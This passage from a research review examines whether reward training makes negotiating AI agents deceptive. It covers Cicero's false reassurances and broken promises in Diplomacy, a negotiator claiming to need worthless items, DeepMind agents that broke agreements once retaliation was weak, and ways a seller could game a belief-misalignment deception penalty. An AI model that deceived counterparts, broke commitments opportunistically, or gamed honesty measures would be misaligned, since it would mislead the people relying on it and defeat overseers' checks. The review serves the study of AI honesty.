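Reward training never changed Cicero's language model, unlike the Facebook negotiator's, so winning a game with a lie didn't make the model more likely to lie again. Reward could still influence what Cicero said through its plans and through one of the filters that screened its draft messages.

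Most of the filters removed nonsense or drafts that contradicted the plan. In a test with only 20 contradictions, the main check for them caught 65%. Another filter estimated how each of eight drafts would change the recipient's moves, and so Cicero's expected score. If the drafts differed enough, it discarded the worst three. This was meant to stop Cicero from revealing its plans, for example by telling a player which of their territories it was about to attack. Like the Facebook negotiator's rollouts, this filter selected messages by their expected effect on the partner. It favoured concealment, and could also have favoured a false reassurance if the language model happened to write one.

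The planner had little reason to keep a promise. It revised the plan every time Cicero sent or received a message, and Cicero played whichever move came out of the last revision. That was the move a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 · log τ(a)

where u(a) is Cicero's expected share of the final score and τ(a) is the estimated probability that a person who had held the same conversations would make that move. People often do what they have said they will do, so the second term favours keeping promises, but only slightly. Suppose a person would be 20 times as likely to keep a particular promise as to make the move that breaks it. The second term is then worth 0.003 × log 20, or about 0.009, so Cicero would break the promise to gain one percentage point of the score. An average player gets 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect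 its relationships over the rest of the game.

### Forty games against people who didn't know

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation turns and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

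The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that a program was in their game until the study ended. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human. They also worried that players would treat Cicero differently if they knew it was a program, because in an earlier experiment without conversation, some players had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. No message sent during the games suggested that anyone had noticed, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards.

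### The disputed messages

Bakhtin and colleagues say they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but admit that it occasionally contradicted its plans. Mike Lewis, who worked on both Cicero and the Facebook negotiator, went further and said it would "never intentionally backstab". Park and colleagues quote and reject both claims in *AI Deception*. They argue that honest commitment requires someone to be sincere when making a commitment and then to keep it. Cicero's design mainly addressed the first requirement.

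The most serious example Park and colleagues give comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England seemed convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because the agreement with Germany came first, so a later change of plan can't explain Cicero's promise to England.

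The order of events is good evidence that the reassurance was misleading when Cicero sent it, but weaker evidence that the planner produced the deception. An intent listed moves, so it could not express a conditional promise to defend someone. The language model, however, had access to all of Cicero's conversations, including the one with Germany, and had learned from people who sometimes arrange an attack and then reassure the victim. A technical delay could also explain the reassurance, because a separate copy of the agent handled each conversation and could finish writing a message without accounting for what another player had just said. But messages took only 10 to 30 seconds to write, so a delay would explain the reassurance only if it came almost immediately after the agreement. To find out what happened, researchers would need the plan Cicero had when it wrote to England.

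In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. The promise could have matched Cicero's plan when Cicero made it. If so, it became false when the plan changed, and England kept relying on it. The filter that protected Cicero's plans could have blocked any draft message telling England about the change.

In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. That promise, too, may have matched the plan at the time. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to make gains in Turkey and then betray it. This explanation is more doubtful than the original promise. The planner predicted other players' moves, so it may have predicted a Russian attack, but it passed only moves to the language model, not the reasons for them. The language model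 had to produce a plausible reason itself, and Brown and colleagues report that it was bad at explaining complex decisions.

Cicero once went offline for ten minutes because of a technical fault. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The message was false when Cicero sent it, and no change of plan was involved. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The lie more likely came from imitation, as with the charity bots that could repeat a persuader's school memories as their own. People chat about their personal lives during games, so the language model invented details about its own. Brown and colleagues knew this and had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce the problem.

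Park and colleagues' definition counts that message as deception because it includes false beliefs that a system causes by imitating text. The message probably isn't deception under the definition used here, because it seems to have come from imitation alone. The reassurance to England is a stronger candidate because it concerned a move that would benefit Cicero, but whether it counts also depends on why the message got through.

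Park and colleagues report "numerous examples" of deception in the transcripts. They don't give a rate, so their examples can't show whether Cicero misled people more often than a human player would have.

### Counting broken promises

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 new games, each with two to four people recruited from Diplomacy forums and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. This time the players knew a program was taking part, though not which powers it controlled. They recorded their planned moves before each round of talks and marked any message they received that they thought was a lie. Cicero won 20 of the games.

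The researchers used software to extract the moves mentioned in each message. If a player committed to a move and then didn't make it, the software counted a broken commitment. If a player adopted a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan, it counted a successful persuasion attempt.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Recipient suspected a lie | Broken commitments | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
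|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 14.4% | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 7.1% | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | not measured | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | not measured | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, yet it broke commitments in a smaller share of its messages than they did. When experts checked a sample from four games, they judged that only 5 of the 289 messages players had marked as lies were lies.

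Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive than Cicero, but Cicero sent about twice as many messages per player. Across all recipients, each copy of Cicero broke nearly as many detected commitments per game as each person did (about 1.3 versus 1.4). A fairer comparison would divide each side's broken commitments by the number of commitments it made.

The detector is also inaccurate. In a sample of 4,792 messages, it found 20 of the 28 that experts considered deceptive and wrongly flagged 19 others. It misses false promises of alliance, because these don't mention a specific move. It also compares each promise with the final orders, so it can't show whether a promise was false from the start or was broken after a change of plan. People's promises have the same ambiguity. One player told Germany that he would keep out of Burgundy, marked the message as true, and then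 moved there. Researchers could resolve this for Cicero by comparing each promise with Cicero's plan at the time.

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. Players may have been less willing to take suggestions from a player they suspected of being a program, so the gap doesn't necessarily reflect the quality of Cicero's arguments. They marked 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other, perhaps because they believed it didn't hold grudges.

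Cicero's messages may have contributed little to its success. In 180 further games among seven copies of Cicero, the researchers let three copies send ordinary messages, messages about moves only, or random messages from old games. The best condition yielded 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, a difference that could be chance, whereas playing France instead of Russia yielded 2.8 more. People may respond to conversation more than copies of Cicero do, so this result doesn't rule out an effect in the league.

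Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) later tested Cicero as an adviser in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, showing its suggested moves and messages to 41 players over 12 games. Beginners accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves but only 6.3% of the suggested messages. Experienced players accepted 6.4% of the moves and 3.4% of the messages. Many players sent something close to a suggested message in their own words, so the message figures understate Cicero's influence. In one game, a player had just taken Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked about the attack. Cicero suggested replies that Gu and colleagues describe as feigning ignorance. The player ignored them and asked Turkey for help instead.

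### Whether reward training caused the deception

The league games show that an agent can send misleading messages to real people even though its designers tried to make it honest, but they don't show that reward training was responsible. The language model could have learned to send deceptive messages by imitating human players, without any reward. However, the planner and the filter depended on values learned from reward, so this training may have made Cicero more likely to break a promise or hide an attack. The published examples are consistent with both explanations.

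One way to make progress would be to check whether Cicero's false statements helped it. *Should I Trust You?* provides a method, although the researchers used it to catch human liars. It takes Cicero's learned estimates of how good each outcome is and calculates three quantities for a proposal:

- the bait, which is how much the recipient would gain by going along if the proposer kept their word
- the switch, which is how much worse off the recipient would be if the proposer didn't
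- the edge, which is how much the proposer would gain from the recipient's cooperation while following their own plan.

A classifier combined these with the text of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, 95% of the messages it flagged were lies. If researchers applied the same calculation to Cicero's broken promises and found that most had a large edge, simple errors would be a less likely explanation. Cicero might still have been imitating people, who also tend to lie when it benefits them.

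Testing the effect of reward would require changing Cicero's training. Brown and colleagues built a suitable comparison for another purpose. They replaced the values learned in self-play with values learned only from human games, left the rest of Cicero unchanged, and had each version play against six agents that imitated people. The average score fell from 32.0% with the self-play values to 25.8% with the human-game values. Counting the promises broken in those games would show whether the reward-trained version was also less likely to keep them.

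## Experiments that changed the reward or the partner

Researchers have changed the rewards and training partners of negotiating agents, usually because the agents were too stubborn to make deals with people. Most of these experiments recorded scores and agreement rates but not whether the agents told the truth. Two came closer to measuring honesty. One, a Diplomacy study, counted broken agreements, and the other penalised a seller for giving a buyer false beliefs.

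### Training partners that don't give in

In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) retrained the Facebook negotiator to make it compromise. They argue that the original agent didn't learn to compromise because its training partner gave in too easily. In one of their examples, the partner accepts a division that gives it 0 points and the agent 8. When two copies of the reward-trained agent negotiated with each other, they repeated their demands and never reached a deal.

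One remedy was to train against a tougher partner. Chawla and colleagues trained a selfish agent in the usual way, froze it, and used it as the training partner for a second selfish agent. Both sides scored zero if a conversation reached 20 messages, so the frozen partner could make talks fail just by repeating its demand, and the second agent had to learn to avoid this.

The other remedy was a different reward, taken from an economic model of people who dislike unequal outcomes:

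U = x − 0.75 · max(0, y − x) − 0.75 · max(0, x − y)

Here x is the agent's score and y is its partner's. The agent loses three quarters of a point for every point of difference between the two scores, whoever is ahead. A deal that gives the agent 10 points and its partner 6 is worth 7 to the agent, so the agent would do better with a deal that gives them 8 points each.

Combining the two rewards with three training partners produced six agents. Each negotiated with about 100 people, and failed negotiations count as zero in the averages.

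| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's average score | Person's average score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.6 | 4.7 | 20% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.2 | 4.6 | 24% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.9 | 6.2 | 10% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5% |

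Training with the selfish partner halved the selfish agent's failure rate, and the fair reward lowered it further. Chawla and colleagues call the selfish agent trained with the selfish partner superior, but the agents' own scores did not differ statistically significantly. The clearest gain was for the people who negotiated with that agent, who scored 1.5 points more than those who faced the standard agent.

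The standard agent failed less often here than in 2017, when a third of its negotiations with people ended without a deal. Different scoring may partly explain this. In nearly 30% of cases, the person and the agent entered different divisions at the end. Chawla and colleagues corrected most of these by hand, whereas Lewis and colleagues had scored such mismatches as failures.

Chawla and colleagues didn't measure honesty, but their sample conversations show that agents still asked for items that were worthless to them. In one, the agent trained with the tougher partner valued hats and balls but had no use for the only book. The person offered all the hats. The agent replied, "i need the hats and the book", which was false. The person then added a ball to the offer, and they settled on that division. The agent scored 9 points and the person 7.

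This dialogue resembles feigned interest more closely than the 2017 one does, because the agent claimed to need something worthless and dropped the claim as the offer improved. The agent may also have been confused, since it refused the person's offer of the hats and one ball, then asked for the hats and at least one ball.

The fair reward can favour keeping items that are worthless to the agent, because this stops the other person from outscoring it. In another sample conversation, a fair agent asked for a ball worth 7 points to it and two books worth nothing, and got all three. The person scored 6, so the agent's reward under the formula was 6.25. If the agent had left the books to the person, the person would have scored 10 and the agent's reward would have fallen to 4.75.

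The same formula would have had the opposite effect in the 2017 dialogue about four worthless books. The agent's opening offer, which would have given it 10 points and the person 2, would have been worth only 4 to the agent, while the final deal of 10 to 6 would have been worth 7. The agent would no longer gain by getting the books, but it could still ask for them and give them up later without penalty, since the reward depends only on the final division.

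Letting the buyer walk away has a similar limitation. In the earlier sale example, the seller has a cost of 60, the buyer will pay up to 100, and they agree on the price halfway between the seller's claimed cost and 100. Suppose the buyer now refuses any price above 85. Claiming a cost of 98 would earn the seller nothing, because the buyer would refuse the resulting price of 99. But claiming a cost of 70 would give a price of 85 and a gain of 25, compared with 20 for an honest claim.

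The buyer's refusal limits the size of the lie, but the buyer refuses because of the price, not because the claim is false. If the buyer never discovers the lie, the seller is not penalized for it. A tougher partner could even make a convincing lie more useful, because repeating a demand no longer works. The language-model buyer described earlier, which trained with a seller that resisted low offers, got the price it wanted after falsely saying that it could go no higher.

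### Agents that punish broken agreements

A partner can also respond to dishonesty itself. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in the game Diplomacy in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022). They started with agents that had learned to play without communication, first by imitating people and then through reward training. They kept those skills fixed and added a way to make coded agreements. In one version, two players could agree not to attack each other on the next turn. In the other, they could agree on exactly what each would do. Agents that could make agreements won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't.

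At first, the agreements were binding. Once the researchers let agents break them, those that did had a large advantage. The more sophisticated type chose the best move available to it, assuming its partner would keep the agreement, and won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken an agreement with them. Others retaliated for the rest of the game by choosing moves to maximise

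V(own) − V(betrayer)

where each V is an estimated chance of winning. When most of the players retaliated, agents that broke agreements whenever it suited them won less often than the retaliators.

The researchers then tuned a betrayer to play against six retaliators. It kept its agreements until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and its opponents were weak enough, and the researchers searched for the best threshold for each condition. The most successful version kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its agreements. In games where it broke any, it first did so around turn 82 of 101 with the peace agreements and turn 93 of 110 with the more detailed ones. It won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than the retaliators.

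This study measured one part of honesty, whether agents kept their agreements. The agents exchanged no free text, so they could not lie about anything else. The punishment depended on whether an agent had kept its agreements, unlike the exposure penalties in Taikun, which applied to true and false claims alike.

The punishment worked because players could see every broken agreement as soon as they revealed their moves, and because a betrayer usually had much of the game left to lose. The tuned betrayer therefore waited until its opponents could do little to punish it. A buyer who never learns the seller's cost can't punish a lie about it, and in a one-off sale, even a buyer who discovers the lie afterwards may have no way to retaliate.

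Punishers also hurt their own position, because they give up good moves to harm someone else. Kramár and colleagues found that retaliators could have an incentive to stop retaliating, so the arrangement was not completely stable.

People's honesty may depend on how an agent behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with language-model agents before playing games in which each side could cooperate. Some agents acted fairly, some selfishly and some cooperatively, and human experts labelled the messages. People agreed to cooperate most often with the fair agents and broke fewer promises to them than to the selfish or cooperative ones. The fair agents occasionally broke promises too.

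### Choosing the move separately from the words

Lewis and colleagues found that reward training can also damage an agent's language. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, addressed this by separating strategy from wording. Their agent haggles over items from Craigslist, a task Hua and colleagues later used. It first converts the partner's message into a simple code, such as "propose $50". A neural network then picks a code for the reply. The agent finds a sentence from the human dialogues that fits the code and the conversation, and fills in the price. Reward training changes only how the network picks codes.

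He and colleagues trained separate agents with three rewards, each against a fixed partner that imitated people. The first reward was 1 if a buyer agent got its target price or a seller agent got its listed price, and 0 if the price was halfway between the two. The second favoured prices close to the halfway point, and the third favoured long conversations. Failure to agree earned −1 in every case.

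They then had people on Mechanical Turk negotiate with the agents. The table gives each agent's result on the same price scale as the first reward, apparently counting only completed deals.

| Agent | Negotiations with a deal | Agent's price result | Messages per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84% | 0.06 | 14.0 |
| Rewarded for its own price | 22% | 1.00 | 6.7 |
| Rewarded for fairness | 68% | −0.28 | 7.1 |
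| Rewarded for length | 40% | 0.89 | 11.8 |
| Imitation with hand-written pricing rules | 75% | 0.23 | 11.4 |

The agent rewarded for its own price got its full target whenever it made a deal, but it would not move from that price, and most people left without a deal. With each failure scored as −1, as in training, it averaged about −0.56, compared with about −0.11 for the imitation agent and about −0.08 for the agent with hand-written rules, which made counteroffers by splitting the difference.

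According to He and colleagues, these agents optimised their rewards. But in conversations with people, the other two also did worse than the imitation agent on what they were rewarded for. The fairness agent ended further from the halfway price, and the agent rewarded for length had shorter conversations. Like Chawla and colleagues, the researchers attribute the price agent's stubbornness to a simulated partner that gave in too easily.

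The separation did keep the agents' language from becoming repetitive. When He and colleagues trained comparable agents by rewarding individual words, each agent's three most frequent sentences made up 82% to 100% of its messages.

He and colleagues measured human-likeness but not honesty. Still, their design separates learning to invent lies from repeating false statements made by people. Reward training could teach this agent to insist on a price or ask questions more often, but not to write a new lie. The agent could still repeat a false statement from its collection of human sentences. The researchers had encouraged the people who supplied those sentences to embellish the items, and one buyer pleaded for a discount because her mother was "very sick". That sentence would be false if the agent reused it, because the agent has no mother, and a reused description of one television could be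 wrong about another.

Designers could remove such sentences before anyone used the agent, which they can't do with a model that writes its own. But an agent could still mislead people through its choice of moves after those sentences were removed. As a buyer, the agent rewarded for longer conversations asked a question in 42% of its messages, compared with 30% for the other agents. A seller might reasonably take the questions as a sign of interest, although the agent had learned to ask them because they prolonged the conversation.

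### A penalty for misleading the listener

Abdulhai and colleagues, whose tests of language models came up earlier, made deception itself part of the reward. They penalised an agent according to what its listener ended up believing. They call the measure, which the section on the Facebook negotiator introduced, belief misalignment. Each fact is marked 1 if true and 0 if false, and a language model estimates what the listener believes. The score is

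(1/n) · ( Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ(end)| − Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ(start)| )

where φᵢ is the truth about fact i, bᵢ is the listener's belief about it, and n is the number of messages the speaker sent. A positive score means that the listener ended up further from the truth.

One of their sample conversations shows why they preferred this measure to counting lies. A support agent recommends a laptop that is heavy, has a short battery life and lacks a touchscreen. When the customer asks about the screen, the agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer ends up believing that the laptop has all five features they wanted, although it has only two. A judge that checked each message for deception found none. If the customer had started with one false belief and ended with three after seven messages, the score would be (3 − 1)/7, or about 0.29.

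The study used four tasks. A seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient about how to have more energy, a charity worker asks for a donation, and players divide books, hats and balls in the Facebook game. Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 conversations. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures. With only 60 conversations, its lead over the closest of these could be due to chance.

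Abdulhai and colleagues report that language models are deceptive in about 26% of turns under ordinary prompts, according to one of their measures, in which a model judges each turn separately. This matches the average over the four tasks, where rates ranged from 12% for nutrition advice to 40% for dividing items.

They also report a 43% rate of deception for models trained on human feedback, a common way to make language models more helpful and safe. This figure seems to be an average of belief misalignment scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it can't be compared with the 26%. It may also be mislabeled, because the paper's scores average 0.41 for the six models with such training or similar tuning and 0.43 for the two without it.

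The effect of tuning varied between tasks. In the house task, tuning raised the score of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, from 0.20 to 0.67. In the nutrition task, it lowered the score of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 0.44 to 0.13.

### What the penalty changed

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a small Llama model for the house task, first by imitation and then with rewards based on whole conversations. They used several methods, including PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and KTO (which learns from examples marked as good or bad).

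| House seller | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Imitation | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| KTO, rewarded for the task only | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| KTO, rewarded for the task and penalised for misalignment | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| PPO, penalised for misalignment | 0.11 | 0.40 |

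The headline reduction of 77.6% is the drop from 0.49 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, a general-purpose tuned model, to 0.11 for the PPO seller. It applies only to the house task. Compared with the imitation-trained seller, the reduction is 70%.

The PPO seller's task reward was about a quarter lower than the Instruct model's, although Abdulhai and colleagues say that performance didn't suffer significantly. Training for honesty may not have caused the drop, because the KTO seller trained only to succeed at the task also scored 0.40. Imitating filtered conversations reduced misalignment to 0.25 with no loss of task reward.

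The KTO seller rewarded only for the task also provides a small test of whether rewarding persuasion makes an agent more misleading. Its misalignment was 0.44, compared with 0.37 after imitation alone. The difference is in the direction expected from the earlier argument, but the seller had become worse at the task, so its training evidently didn't select messages that persuaded buyers more effectively.

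The rescaling also makes the 77.6% hard to interpret. Before rescaling, scores in the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If that range was mapped linearly onto 0 to 1, a conversation that didn't change the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs would score about 0.67. The Instruct model's 0.49 would then mean its buyers were, on average, better informed after talking to it. The PPO seller would have informed them better still, but it couldn't have removed 77.6% of the deception, because zero on this scale doesn't mean zero deception.

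Telling a model to be honest did not reliably lower its deception score. In the house task, the instruction raised the score for five of the eight models tested and lowered it for two. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when told to be truthful, but the score may instead be a poor measure of deception in this task.

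### Using the penalty with people

The penalty requires a list of facts, which the designers of a simulation can write themselves. A company selling a real house could also list its size, garage and garden. But the penalty covers only what is on the list, so a seller trained with it could still invent a rival buyer or a recent sale next door if the list didn't cover those claims.

The listener's beliefs are harder to obtain. In the simulation, a language model estimates them from the conversation, and Abdulhai and colleagues assume that the listener believes nearly everything the speaker says. People are often more sceptical, and someone who replies "sounds good" may only be being polite. Researchers could ask real buyers what they believe after each message, but the questions might make them suspicious and change the conversation. It would be more practical to question a sample of buyers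 after the conversation and check the model's estimates against their answers.

A seller may also learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more honest, much as the camera salesperson could raise its predicted satisfaction by changing how many questions it asked. It can lower its deception score by sending more messages, since creating two false beliefs scores 0.5 over four messages but only 0.2 over ten. It can also offset a lie by telling the truth about something else. If it corrects the buyer's mistakes about the garage and the basement and then falsely says that the neighbourhood is quiet, the buyer has fewer false beliefs than before, even if quiet mattered most to them. Designers could fix this by giving more weight to the facts each buyer cares about, or by penalising each new false belief separately.

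Abdulhai and colleagues may have made the seller's task easier by using the same house in every training conversation. Their count of possible training scenarios varies the buyer's wishes and the seller's behaviour but not the features of the house. If the house never changed, the seller could have reduced its score by memorising five correct answers. The researchers tested the seller on conversations it had not trained on, but a stronger test would use houses with different features and real buyers who report their own beliefs. If those buyers ended up with fewer false beliefs than buyers who had talked to the imitation-trained seller, neither the judge nor memorised answers could explain the improvement.
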